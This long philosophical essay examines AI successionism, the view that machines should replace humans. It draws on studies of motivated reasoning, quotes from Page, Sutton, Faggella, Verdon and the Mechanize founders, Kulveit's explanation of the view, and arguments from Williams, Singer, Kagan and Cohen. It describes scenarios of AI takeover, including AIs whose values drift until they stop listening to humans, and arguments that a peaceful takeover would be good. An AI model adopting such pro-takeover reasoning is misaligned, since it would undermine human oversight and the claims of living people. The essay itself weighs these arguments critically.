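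Learning about a bias did little to help people see it in themselves. In another study, 79 of 91 students rated their own personality as better than that of the average Stanford student. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, and said how an objective measure would compare with their ratings. Only 24% of the 79 said it would be less flattering, while 63% thought their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of the students who stood by their ratings or thought them too modest may have been right, since some people are better than average, but probably not so many.

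The last experiment resembles a dispute between people who gain from a technology and people who lose from it. Pronin and colleagues gave 20 pairs of students a supposed test of social intelligence. They gave one student in each pair, chosen at random, a good score and the other a bad one. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the good score considered the test more valid than their partner did. In those 15 pairs, students with good scores rated the test's validity 4.53 out of 7 on average, while their partners rated it 2.13.

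Both students then saw each other's scores and ratings, and judged how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. Successful students rated the influence at 5.00 for their partner and 3.67 for themselves. Unsuccessful students gave almost equal ratings, 3.60 for their partner and 3.40 for themselves. The students who had benefited from the test were therefore much readier to explain away the complaints of those who hadn't.

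They may have been partly right, since the unsuccessful students' ratings were further from the middle of the scale. The groups were also small, and when the researchers asked whether each rating reflected a "self-protective" tendency, without asking about the influence of the score, the difference between how students judged themselves and their partners was not statistically significant. Still, random assignment decided who did well, so the successful students had no special knowledge of the test to justify their confidence.

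Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people sometimes know that moral concerns influence their beliefs, and approve of it. A translator may feel that thinking well of the software that is replacing her colleagues would be disloyal to them. If she knows this and considers it right, telling her that she is biased won't change her mind. A critic would have to convince her that loyalty is a reason to defend her colleagues' jobs but not to believe that the software translates badly.

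## Are the people who welcome replacement reasoning more impartially?

People who welcome replacement often believe they have overcome a bias that everyone else still has. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk in 2015 of "speciesism", which means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Page thought humans should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed. The story comes from Musk and others who heard the argument, and Page doesn't seem to have given his own version.

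If Page was right, people who resist machine successors are protecting their own group, and people who welcome them are more impartial. But "impartial" has two meanings. A moral view is impartial if it gives no extra weight to one's own family, country or species, while a person's reasoning is impartial if their wishes don't influence it. Someone can adopt an impartial moral view because it makes them rich. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*, a critique of utilitarian ethics at AI companies, quotes the philanthropist Zell Kravinsky, who said he "would not let many children die so my kids could live". Kravinsky gave away most of his fortune and one of his kidneys, so self-interest doesn't explain his view well, but it may better explain some people's enthusiasm for machine successors.

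### The case for a successor

Successionists want intelligent machines to take our place, or at least see nothing to mourn if that happens. Other people who would accept human extinction, such as philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, want humans to disappear so that there are no more creatures like us, as Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* explains.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described replacement by machines as a kind of parenthood. He was less alarmed by future machines than many others were because he saw them as our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in Kulveit, 2025, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*). Parents expect their children to outlive them, and many hope their children will surpass them. On this view, humanity continues in the machines that inherit its knowledge.

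Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes the same comparison. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay in which he asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

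Comparing machines to children appeals to partiality, though. Parents favour their children because the children are theirs, and a strictly impartial observer wouldn't care who had built a machine. Humans also already have children, who expect to inherit the world, and few parents would let a new child kill an existing one.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, relies less on kinship. He argues that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and compares it to a flame that humans, as the torch, only carry at present. If AI could carry the flame much further, and experience bliss and forms of value that humans can't imagine, he thinks humans should let it. He calls such an AI a "worthy successor". Because his argument depends on the AI being conscious, someone who accepts it has good reason to oppose an AI that would conquer the universe and feel nothing.

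The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who helped start the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement in 2022, makes a thermodynamic argument for it. He cites Jeremy England's theory that matter can rearrange itself to capture and dissipate more energy from its surroundings. He infers that the universe favours futures in which matter has become ever better at this, and that people should help by building more intelligent systems. He writes that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

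Even if the physics is right, a natural tendency doesn't give anyone a duty to assist it. Gravity makes people fall off ladders, but that doesn't oblige us to push them. *Alignment and succession: the ideology of successionism*, a critical essay, adds that entropy reaches its maximum when everything is a dispersed cloud of gas, which nobody would consider a good future.

The essay also distinguishes two kinds of successionism, which match the loss of control and the loss of existence. "Control successionism" holds that humans shouldn't steer the future. "Experiential successionism" holds that a universe containing only AIs could be at least as good as one with humans in it. A person can accept a mild form of the first, such as handing some government offices to incorruptible machines, and still be appalled by the second.

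The essay's example of what is wrong with successionist reasoning is someone who offers to replace a real forest with plastic plants that are greener and "plantier". One commenter answered that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and described a better one, with trees the size of redwoods, glowing mushrooms, peaches and no mosquitoes. He would be happy for it to replace many poorer forests, but not all of them. He also imagined people who know a future AI well, find it wiser and more compassionate than themselves, and choose it as their descendant instead of having children. That wish is recognizably human and doesn't depend on any theory about entropy, but choosing a successor for oneself is different from choosing one for other people.

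### Good, inevitable or both

Many successionists also say that succession is inevitable, which is a separate claim. Sutton argued for it in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that nobody governs the world as a whole, so humanity can't agree on how to run it. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

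None of this shows whether the outcome would be good. An astronomer who predicts that the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable isn't recommending it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man at a big AI lab who thinks humans will permanently lose control to a superintelligence and nobody can stop this now. "It's not my preferred outcome", he told her, though he thought it much better than everyone dying. Faggella, by contrast, campaigns for a worthy successor but seems to doubt that one is bound to arrive, since campaigning would then have little point.

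Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the company Mechanize with the aim of automating all work, combine the two claims. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Critics replied that the world has far fewer nuclear weapons than at the peak of the Cold War and has avoided using them, so people must have some control over the course of technology. One added that how an inevitable outcome comes about still matters, since people in a car that has to stop would rather it braked than hit a wall.

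### Who welcomes it

Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. To attend, Vox's reporter had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. She met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. A researcher from a major AI company told her that humans needn't survive. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on because AIs have learned from human text. A biologist hoped that AI would merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, and expected only a select group of people to make the transition.

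As these two show, the guests disagreed about whether anyone human would be left. Some were transhumanists, who want to improve the species and keep some version of it going. Torres (2026) objects in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label makes it easy to overlook how many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by AI but still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves.

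Vox calls successionism highly influential and says it is not a fringe view. There is better evidence that the view is influential than that many people hold it. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. But an investor can like acceleration without caring what comes after humanity, and a guest at a symposium may disagree with the host. At Faggella's symposium, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

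So far, successionists seem to have a loose network of friends, funders and social media accounts rather than an organization with members and a programme. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who used to share the view, describes its supporters as a growing but still small group.

It can be hard to tell whether somebody welcomes replacement. In October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer). Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement. If they were right, Musk has moved a long way towards Page's view, but his sentence leaves open whether humans would still be around.

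No published survey seems to have measured how common successionism is. The big surveys of AI researchers were about a different question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses one with 2,778 participants that led to headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A researcher who gave that answer might have dreaded the outcome or looked forward to it. A useful survey would have separate questions about giving AI control and about human extinction, because many people who would accept AI administrators would presumably reject extinction.

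### Kulveit's explanation

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but his essay is mainly about why it spreads. He argues that it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument that humans might not stay in control of much more powerful minds. They help build those minds anyway, even though, like almost everyone, they want to see themselves as good people.

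Other tensions affect people outside the AI companies too. People feel a kind of grief in advance about becoming obsolete, because machines may undermine the achievements and relevance they value. Extinction is dreadful to think about. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and they have learned from a few centuries of experience that technology usually makes life better.

An ideology that resolves all this can arise without anyone designing it. People recombine ideas already in circulation and pass on the combinations that bring relief, whether or not they are true. Believing that humans are cruel and irrational apes makes losing them seem less sad. A developer who feared he was endangering humanity can see himself as raising its heirs if he believes AIs are our children or our moral superiors, and he can stop feeling guilty if he believes succession is destiny.

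This doesn't explain why anyone would settle on successionism in particular. Kulveit himself lists more popular ways to relieve the same tension, such as believing that the risk is low or that it's better if the good guys build AI first. A developer who believes the risk is low gets just as much relief as one who welcomes extinction, and other people will find his view easier to accept.

Kulveit predicts that the tension will be stronger the closer people are to advanced AI, both in time and in their social circle. Successionism should therefore be more common in AI labs than among, say, database programmers who have read the same arguments. The guest list at Faggella's symposium fits this prediction, but labs may also attract people who already liked the idea.

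### Money, survival and resignation

Money is a simpler motive, since someone with shares in an AI company gains if the public sees replacing workers as noble. Keum and Wang's workplace reviews and Pronin and colleagues' experiment with test scores both suggest that people think well of whatever benefits them, but neither was about human extinction. Selling AI doesn't require anyone to welcome extinction, and welcoming it in public could frighten customers.

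In some circles, welcoming replacement may bring status. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and that people there admire building something disruptive, such as Mechanize. Someone there who wants to seem bold has a reason to exaggerate how little they worry about the future of humans.

Some people hope to survive personally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told The New Yorker in 2016 that the most extreme way of merging with machines would be uploading our brains into the cloud, and added "I'd love that". According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he later signed up with the start-up Nectome to have his brain digitized when he dies. Truthdig, which is hostile to him, concludes that his best case includes human extinction, while Altman presents merging as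 the way to avoid dying out. The hope of survival could explain why someone wants to merge with AI, but not why someone who expects AI to kill everyone, himself included, is cheerful about it.

People may also come to prefer what they think they can't prevent. One of Kulveit's readers compared succession with death, which many people call natural or essential to a meaningful life, perhaps because they can't escape it. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* predicts that losing control to machines "will probably feel fine", because people will develop a culture that explains why it is good. The title refers to a prophecy of renewal that led many Xhosa in southern Africa to kill their cattle in 1856 and 1857, after which tens of thousands starved. But the man at Teslo's AI lab thought the loss of control was certain and still didn't like it, so resignation doesn't always turn into approval.

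A successionist might reply that he is arguing against his own interest, which should make him more credible. The hospital director would learn more from the radiologist's praise of the software that threatened her job than from her criticism of it. But the radiologist would lose her salary soon, while a successionist may receive the money and admiration now and expect the replacement long after his death. A successionist who expects it within ten years, owns no shares in AI, and has no plan to upload himself is more credible.

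### Objections to explaining the view by its motives

The AI researcher Richard Ngo commented that one could write a similar essay about "AI safety". People who warn of extinction also get to be heroes, and another commenter cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that they enjoy feeling they have a secret, high-stakes insight. A third reader wondered whether he found it comfortable to expect doom, since further bad news would hurt less and failure wouldn't be his fault. Kulveit replied that he had some similar concerns about beliefs in doom, and accepted that he should have used several examples.

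An explanation that works equally well for a belief and its opposite can't help anyone choose between them, though it could still correctly explain why both spread. Ngo also objected, on grounds of both manners and logic, to psychologizing opponents before answering their arguments, and Kulveit had left his counterarguments to an appendix.

Nobody has tested the explanation either. Psychologists have studied resistance to machines in experiments with thousands of participants, but the evidence about people who welcome machine successors consists of a plausible essay, some public statements, and a reporter's conversations with people who spoke anonymously. One commenter's rival explanation fits that evidence equally well. He thought that most successionists never felt any fear or sadness, because they assume that progress is good and don't seriously consider the downsides.

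If Kulveit is right, successionism should appeal most to developers who feel torn about their work, and if the commenter is right, it should appeal most to those whose work doesn't trouble them. Researchers could also adapt Bastian and colleagues' study of meat eaters by reminding half of a group of AI developers that their work might endanger people, then asking the whole group how good a future without humans would be. If the reminder made developers rate that future more favourably but had no such effect on people in other professions, that would support Kulveit's account.

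Many successionists have also thought about value at length. One of Kulveit's critics argued that reasoning about ethics and consciousness plays a substantial part in most successionists' views. Kulveit answered that these subjects are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any position, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. His first point applies equally to arguments for keeping humans in charge. The second is stronger, though he gives no count.

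How much someone reasons is little evidence of impartiality, since people with a conclusion to protect can build careful arguments for it, as Kunda pointed out. It's more useful to examine their premises. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* wrote that he feels no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs, because he expects neither to share his present values. Readers can accept or reject that premise without knowing his occupation. Another defender of succession argued that humans will probably destroy themselves with or without AI, and that powerful AI would at least keep some intelligence alive. He said he doesn't work in AI, so the builder's guilt that Kulveit describes can't be his motive, though fear of extinction could be.

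### Barnett's answer

Kulveit has also applied his explanation to the founders of Mechanize. Responding to their essay on inevitability in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, he guessed that when people stake their careers, fortune and status on making human labour worthless, "their minds will work really hard to not see the choice". A commenter objected that the founders had held similar views well before they started the company.

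Kulveit then quoted a scenario Barnett had described about two years earlier, in which humans gradually hand power to AIs whose values drift until the AIs stop listening to them, ending in human disempowerment or extinction. Barnett had called this "very bad" and suggested that people might use AI to foresee and reduce the danger. His later essay presented automation as inevitable and left out such possibilities, which Kulveit took as support for his charge.

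Barnett replied that he still largely agreed with his old comment but had worded it poorly. He said he had meant to condemn AIs that seize power by force, and had far fewer objections to humans willingly transferring power through legal and economic processes. He cited another of his comments from 2023, "A peaceful AI takeover would be good, IMO". He said he wants to accelerate AI because it could bring medical breakthroughs that save billions of lives.

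The second comment predates Mechanize, so it is good evidence that Barnett's favourable view of a peaceful takeover didn't come from the company. It doesn't address Kulveit's narrower point, that Barnett had become surer that nobody could change the course of events. A stake in the company might explain that change, but so might two years of further thought. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their reply to people who say their work will destroy the world *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and they could also object that claims about their own motives are unfalsifiable.

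Another participant asked Barnett about a takeover in which AIs broke no laws but bought up the farmland for other purposes, leaving large numbers of people unable to provide for themselves. Barnett agreed that it would be bad if many people became destitute and died, whoever caused it. He thinks this is unlikely because he expects automation to create so much wealth that dividends, welfare and charity could support everyone. An economist could challenge this economic and political forecast without knowing that Barnett runs a company.

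## Is it a prejudice to prefer humans to more capable machines?

When Page accused Musk of speciesism, he was criticizing the preference for humans, whatever Musk's motive for it. If the preference is like favouring people of one's own race, even someone with nothing to lose from being replaced should give it up. Suppose for the sake of argument that the machines are conscious and that their lives can go well or badly, since few people would call it a prejudice to put humans first if the machines felt nothing.

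### Williams's defence of loyalty to humans

*The Human Prejudice*, an essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams published after his death in 2003, argues that people can put humans first without believing that humans matter to the universe. Most Renaissance thinkers believed that humans do matter to it, while others, such as Bertrand Russell, have felt that humans hardly matter in a universe so large. Williams thought both views assumed a cosmic scale of importance. If there is no such scale, humans can't rank high or low on it.

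Humans still matter to humans. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Critics want a further reason for preferring humans, such as our languages or culture. Williams replied that these also matter from a human point of view, and that without that point of view it's unclear why anybody should prefer human culture to the great variety of insects.

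The same reply applies to people who would hand the world to machines because they are more intelligent or more conscious. On Williams's view, the spread of Faggella's flame of consciousness has no cosmic importance. Faggella may care about it more than he cares about humans, but someone with the opposite priorities hasn't missed a fact about the universe.

Critics can reject the preference without appealing to what matters to the universe. The course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that a human being can also judge from a human point of view that humans are not more important. The question is then which group loyalties are acceptable, and Williams's argument about the universe doesn't settle it.

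### Wise aliens

Williams explored the question with a story about aliens. If they came to destroy us, we would defend ourselves, and he considered this case easy. He then imagined benevolent aliens with long experience of running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities.

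Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist with a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams mainly argues that everyone would understand the slogan. It appeals to loyalty to one's species, which people already rely on but rarely have to explain, because no other animal can dispute it.

In the last version of the story, the aliens conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams was challenging people who dismiss loyalty to the species as a prejudice, not claiming that wise aliens would think this way. If these people hesitated to agree with the aliens, he asked, how could they be sure that their hesitation wasn't one more self-serving prejudice? Williams thought "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left.

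Peter Singer, who is best known for making the charge of speciesism, accepted Williams's challenge. Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could see no alternative to removing us. But if it were true, Singer said, the courageous answer would be "I'm on the side that does what is right". The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied that self-interest could justify resistance even if morality required people to give way. Grau objects that this doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether people could justify resistance morally.

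They could, if they believe it is wrong to kill anyone who hasn't consented. They could explain this principle to the aliens, whom it would also protect, and it requires no special loyalty to humans. The story is therefore a problem mainly for people who think only outcomes matter.

### Would the same loyalty excuse racism?

A racist can also say "he's one of us", but Williams saw a difference between how people defend racism and how they defend putting humans first. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom offered race alone as a reason. They claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false but looked relevant. People who put humans first don't usually rely on any further claim like this.

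Savulescu replied that this difference is accidental, because a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and refuse to say more. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) calls his critique the most thorough attack on Williams's argument. Grau answers that Williams never offered the difference as proof that loyalty to humans isn't a prejudice. Grau is correct, but the objection remains that if loyalty needs no justification, racists don't have to justify theirs.

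Singer's case against speciesism starts from the principle that like interests deserve equal consideration. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet illustrates this with a man who listens to Chopin and a pig that wallows in mud. If the man and the pig benefit equally, their interests are equal, and Singer would give them equal weight. He would presumably do the same for the interests of a conscious machine.

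In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) writes that he long found Singer's charge compelling but now doubts it. As Jaquet explains, Kagan objects that "like interests" is ambiguous. If it means interests that are equally good for those who have them, the principle conflicts with common judgements. Many people think that a murderer's misery in prison matters less than an innocent prisoner's, or that parents should care more about their own child than about a stranger's. If it means interests that are alike in every morally relevant way, Singer has to assume that species isn't morally relevant, which is what he wanted to prove.

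Singer chose the first meaning and replied that punishing the guilty deters crime. Jaquet points out that deterrence explains why we should punish a murderer, but not why his pain should count for less.

Jaquet still thinks speciesism is wrong, because belonging to a species is a merely biological property. Like skin colour, it implies nothing about a being's mind, and he argues that such a property can't justify giving equal interests unequal weight. This is a more serious problem for anyone who prefers humans to machines, since being made of flesh rather than silicon seems to be the same kind of property. Savulescu imagined discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon, which probably wouldn't bother us very much.

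Grau agrees, but he thinks this is because "human" in moral thought is an everyday concept, much older than genetics, that would include our silicon neighbours. This is a good answer to the charge that the preference is arbitrary, but it also makes machines harder to exclude. If people count our silicon neighbours as human because they have always lived among us, they might one day do the same for a machine that grew up in a family and mourned its grandmother.

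Defenders can also compare loyalty to humans with a mother's loyalty to her child. She may save her own child from drowning first, but she may not steal another child's medicine. Racists have often done something closer to stealing, by denying people votes, wages or safety they were owed. Loyalty to humans might therefore be acceptable as long as it only affects who gets help beyond what they are owed.

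But someone who gave extra help only to strangers of his own race would still be doing something wrong, so the relationship must also have value. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) suggest that humans' shared history could be such a relationship. During that history, humans developed the abilities that set them apart from other animals, and they shared this part of their past only with each other. Pugh et al. conclude that a partiality based on this history would be weak at best.

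If humans are entitled to put humans first because they are "us", machines are entitled to put machines first for the same reason. Williams quotes the philosopher Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down. Loyalty to other humans can give people a reason to defend themselves, but they can't expect that reason to persuade the machines.

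Williams also noticed that many people oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans are the dominant group today, as their treatment of farmed pigs shows. If machines outdid humans at everything and held the power, humans would be closer to a subordinate group, such as a small nation trying to keep its language.

### Persons and humans

Kagan argues that most people aren't speciesists. They care about whether someone is a person, which means roughly a rational and self-aware being. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a blog post about one of his lectures, gives the example of Superman, whom nobody considers less important for belonging to another species.

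Pugh and colleagues test the idea by changing Williams's example of a burning building. If the people inside are permanently unconscious, the call to mobilize every possible resource is much less convincing. If a rescuer can save either a permanently unconscious human or a kind alien who is a person, they think she must save the alien. But if the human is also a person, they think she may save the human, so being human matters in these cases only as a tie-breaker.

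Some humans never become persons, for example because of a brain injury in early infancy. Kagan proposes "modal personism" to explain why they still matter more than animals. On this view, moral status also depends on whether someone *could* have been a person. DeGrazia objects in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status* (2016) that a football team gets no points for a kick that could have gone in. He adds that if scientists learned to turn dogs into persons, every normal dog would be a creature that could have been a person. The same might then be true of a simple chatbot that engineers could develop into a person. Kagan himself isn't confident that anyone can adequately defend modal personism. Setiya instead argues in *Humanism* that being human is itself ethically relevant, a view that respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities.

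If persons are what matters, a machine that is a person matters as much as a human does, but that is no reason to replace anybody. Superman, for example, matters as much as Lois Lane, but it doesn't follow that Metropolis should replace her with a second Superman.

The argument for replacement is stronger if more capable persons matter more. Savulescu seems to accept this, although Grau finds his position hard to determine. Grau quotes him as saying that, on one version of the view, "smarter people DO have more of a right to live", and that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". On the alternative view, everyone above a certain threshold has the same moral status. Most people would be appalled if a hospital saved a professor before a porter because she was cleverer, so they need a reason to think differently when the cleverer patient is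 a machine.

If greater abilities did bring higher moral status, that could be a reason not to create beings more capable than we are. *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own* makes this argument about radically enhanced humans. It argues that losing relative standing would seriously harm ordinary people, and that benefits to the enhanced would not make up for this harm. The argument would apply equally to machines.

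### Keeping what is already valuable

Someone could admit that machine successors would be better than humans and still have a reason to keep humans. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them.

G. A. Cohen describes two ways of valuing a thing that go beyond the amount of value in it. A person can value it as the particular thing it is. Pugh and colleagues give the example of the Great Pyramid, which we might have good reason to keep even if we could replace it with a finer one. A person can also value a thing because of its relation to her, as a family might keep a worn-out table that a grandfather built. Cohen thinks both ways of valuing apply to human beings, who are valuable creatures and also "are us". He wouldn't want to remove all our bad features, because he sees some of them as part of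 what we are.

Unlike a pyramid, however, humanity survives only by replacing people with other people, since almost everyone now alive will be dead in a hundred years. Cohen's argument therefore applies most directly to individuals, as a reason not to destroy one person to make room for a better one. It applies to the species only if humanity as a whole is also a valuable thing, as a language is.

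This is plausible, since people mourn a language even when its last speakers died peacefully in old age. But Latin gradually turned into Italian, and hardly anyone thinks Italian destroyed it. If humans slowly changed into something else, it would likewise be hard to say what had been lost and when. Pugh and colleagues argue that much human enhancement would improve human nature rather than replace it, and that longer lives would preserve much of what people value about being human.

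Philosophers also disagree about what makes Cohen's examples persuasive. Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) explains them by the pain of losing things people are attached to. On that explanation, the reason to keep humanity would disappear if nobody minded its end. Sass's *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes that someone who judges actions only by their results can explain many of the examples by counting a thing's history as part of its value. Machines would then have to be good enough to make up for the loss of human history. Pugh and colleagues suspect a simple bias toward the status quo, which Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to detect.

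Even Cohen conceded that a large enough gain can justify a replacement, though he thought people should still mourn what they lose. His argument is therefore much stronger against replacing humanity for a slight improvement than for a tenfold one.

It also doesn't count against machines that live alongside humans. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) argues that new forms of life needn't wipe out older ones, and points out that birds and lizards still exist long after mammals arose. Williams gives a less reassuring precedent, writing that other hominid species have disappeared, "probably with our assistance".

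### Projects that need someone to continue them

The end of humanity could also matter to people who will die long before it happens. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how much of what we do depends on expecting others to live after us. He imagined a person who will live a full life but knows that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after her death. In another scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but humans have become infertile.

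Scheffler thought many activities would then seem pointless. A scientist would have little reason to start work on a cure for cancer that might take fifty years, and even writing novels or studying history might lose its appeal. People know they will die, and this doesn't usually stop them from working. Scheffler concluded that, in some respects, the survival of people who don't exist yet matters more to us than our own.

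Whether machines could replace those people depends on the project. A cure for human cancer needs human patients. A mathematician who hopes that somebody will build on her theorem might be content with a machine, especially one that enjoyed the proof. A man who restores his village church probably wants there to be villagers. For all three projects, machines that cared about none of these things would be no better than an empty planet.

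People therefore have a stake in the human future that isn't vanity. It is uncertain how large that stake is, since people in a childless world could still play music, relieve pain and look after their friends. The stake also doesn't give them a right to successors. A historian may hope that her neighbours will have grandchildren who read her books, but the neighbours have no duty to provide them.

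According to Pugh and colleagues, Scheffler doubts that the value of relationships can justify partiality toward humanity as a whole. His argument about projects doesn't rely on that justification, because people can depend on future humans without owing them more than they owe other beings.

### Replacing lives with better ones

Utilitarians judge actions by how much they increase or reduce welfare. On a simple version of this view, creating a new life can make up for ending another that would have gone equally well. If a farmer painlessly kills a hen and raises an equally happy one in its place, total welfare stays the same. Singer took this idea seriously for animals with no sense of their own future, but he thought persons were different because they have plans and want to go on living.

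Suppose 8 billion people each have 10 units of welfare ahead of them, and 8 billion machines could each have 100. The table shows how much welfare each view would count, in billions of units.

| | Total view | View counting only those who already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Humans live on and nobody builds the machines | 80 | 80 |
| Humans die now and machines replace them | 800 | 0 |
| Humans and machines both live | 880 | 80 |

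On the total view, we add up everyone's welfare, including that of beings who will exist only if we create them. Replacing humans would then be ten times as good as carrying on without machines. There could also be fewer machines than humans, since just over 800 million of them would have more welfare than all of humanity.

But coexistence scores highest, so the total view supports replacement only if humans and machines can't both have the land and energy they need. If they can't, each human replaced by a machine adds 90 units. Singer's point about plans doesn't necessarily change the result. We could subtract something for every plan that a person's death cuts short, but machines with enough plans of their own could make up for that loss too.

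If we count only those who already exist, the machines' welfare is no reason to create them, because they lose nothing if they are never created. Killing everyone would destroy 80 billion units of welfare and produce no gain that counts. This view is closer to what most people believe, but it also gives no reason against creating 8 billion machines that would suffer, because they don't exist yet either.

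The view also protects humans only until somebody builds the machines, because their welfare counts once they exist. If the two groups later had to compete for the same power stations, the comparison would be 80 against 800, and humans would lose. Anyone who relies on this view to protect humanity therefore has good reason to be very careful about what they create.

Utilitarians sometimes defend their calculations by imagining an impartial observer who cares equally about everyone's suffering. Williams doubted that they had considered what this would be like. He thought that if we really felt all the world's suffering, we would find it unendurable and annihilate the planet if we could. Singer and Savulescu replied that the observer would also take happiness into account, and Singer said that only an extreme pessimist would then expect the observer to choose destruction.

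This is a reasonable reply, but it treats one being's happiness as compensation for another's suffering. That might work for an observer who felt both, but a woman who dies to make room for a happy machine is not compensated, because she never feels its happiness.

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the philosopher Tom Regan complained that utilitarians treat individuals like cups and value only what the cups contain. If that were right, emptying one cup to fill a bigger one would do no harm. Regan held that all beings whose lives can go well or badly for them have equal value in themselves, so nobody may destroy one of them just to produce more welfare elsewhere.

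Regan's objection also applies to machines, provided they have lives of this kind. On this view, it would be wrong for humans to switch them off to make room for happier humans. The objection doesn't give anyone a reason to create successors, whether human or machine, because a being who never exists isn't wronged.

### A worse outcome and a wrong done to someone

A surgeon who secretly kills a healthy visitor and uses his organs to save five patients leaves more people alive than if he did nothing. Most people would still call him a murderer. They may agree that five deaths are worse than one, but they think the surgeon wronged the visitor, who had a right not to be killed.

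The surgeon's patients existed and needed help, whereas machines that nobody has built don't need anything, so they aren't worse off if humans refuse to make way for them. Killing people to create happier machines is therefore harder to justify than what the surgeon did.

Living people also have claims not to be dispossessed or overruled without their consent, and these claims don't depend on how much the successor is worth. In the same way, a thief who steals a painting wrongs its owner even if the thief appreciates it more.

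The claims differ in strength. Governments sometimes force people to sell their land for a railway, and many citizens accept this if the price is fair and the owners can appeal, but nobody would accept a compulsory purchase of someone's life. Democracies often overrule minorities, but a minority can campaign to reverse the decision. People who permanently hand control to machines take that chance away from everyone else. This is also a reason to resist Williams's benevolent managers, even if they would run our societies better than we do.

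People can give up their own claims but not other people's. If 99% of people voted for humanity to die, that would not make it permissible to kill the other 1%.

Someone can defend all these claims without preferring humans to machines. If a machine is a person, it has the same claim not to be killed, and humans would wrong it by destroying it to make room for a better model. The charge of speciesism therefore doesn't refute these objections to a violent takeover.

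### If replacement is gradual and voluntary

Now suppose machines replace humans over two centuries without anyone using force. People have fewer children because they prefer to spend their lives in other ways. They vote to give one public office after another to machines and sell their land at prices they are glad to accept. The last human is well cared for and dies at 94.

On the total view, this is a great success, because machines add 720 billion units of welfare each time they replace a generation of 8 billion people. If we count only those who exist today, the replacement makes no difference, because the people now alive get 80 billion units in total either way.

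A real transition would probably be harder to classify as voluntary or forced. A couple might have no children because machines have driven up the price of every home big enough for a family. Nobody has broken the law or threatened them, but they would hardly say they chose freely. Barnett distinguishes seizing power by force from transferring it through legal and economic processes, but a legal transfer isn't necessarily voluntary. People consent to one only if they could refuse it and still live decently, which here means being able to afford a home and children.

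A generation that permanently gives up control to machines also decides for its children, who had no vote. Every generation makes choices that affect the next, but later generations can often change course. A voluntary transfer could leave them that option if, for example, the machines' authority expired every ten years unless people renewed it. This would work only as long as enough people understood the machines' decisions to be able to judge them.

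If people met all these conditions, no one would have a claim against being replaced, but Cohen's reason for keeping a valuable thing and the loyalty Williams defended would remain. These are good reasons to have children, teach them what humans have made, and try to persuade others to do the same. They don't create a duty, since nobody owes it to humanity to become a parent. The radiologist's brother could mourn the end of the species and be right that the world had lost something no machine could replace.

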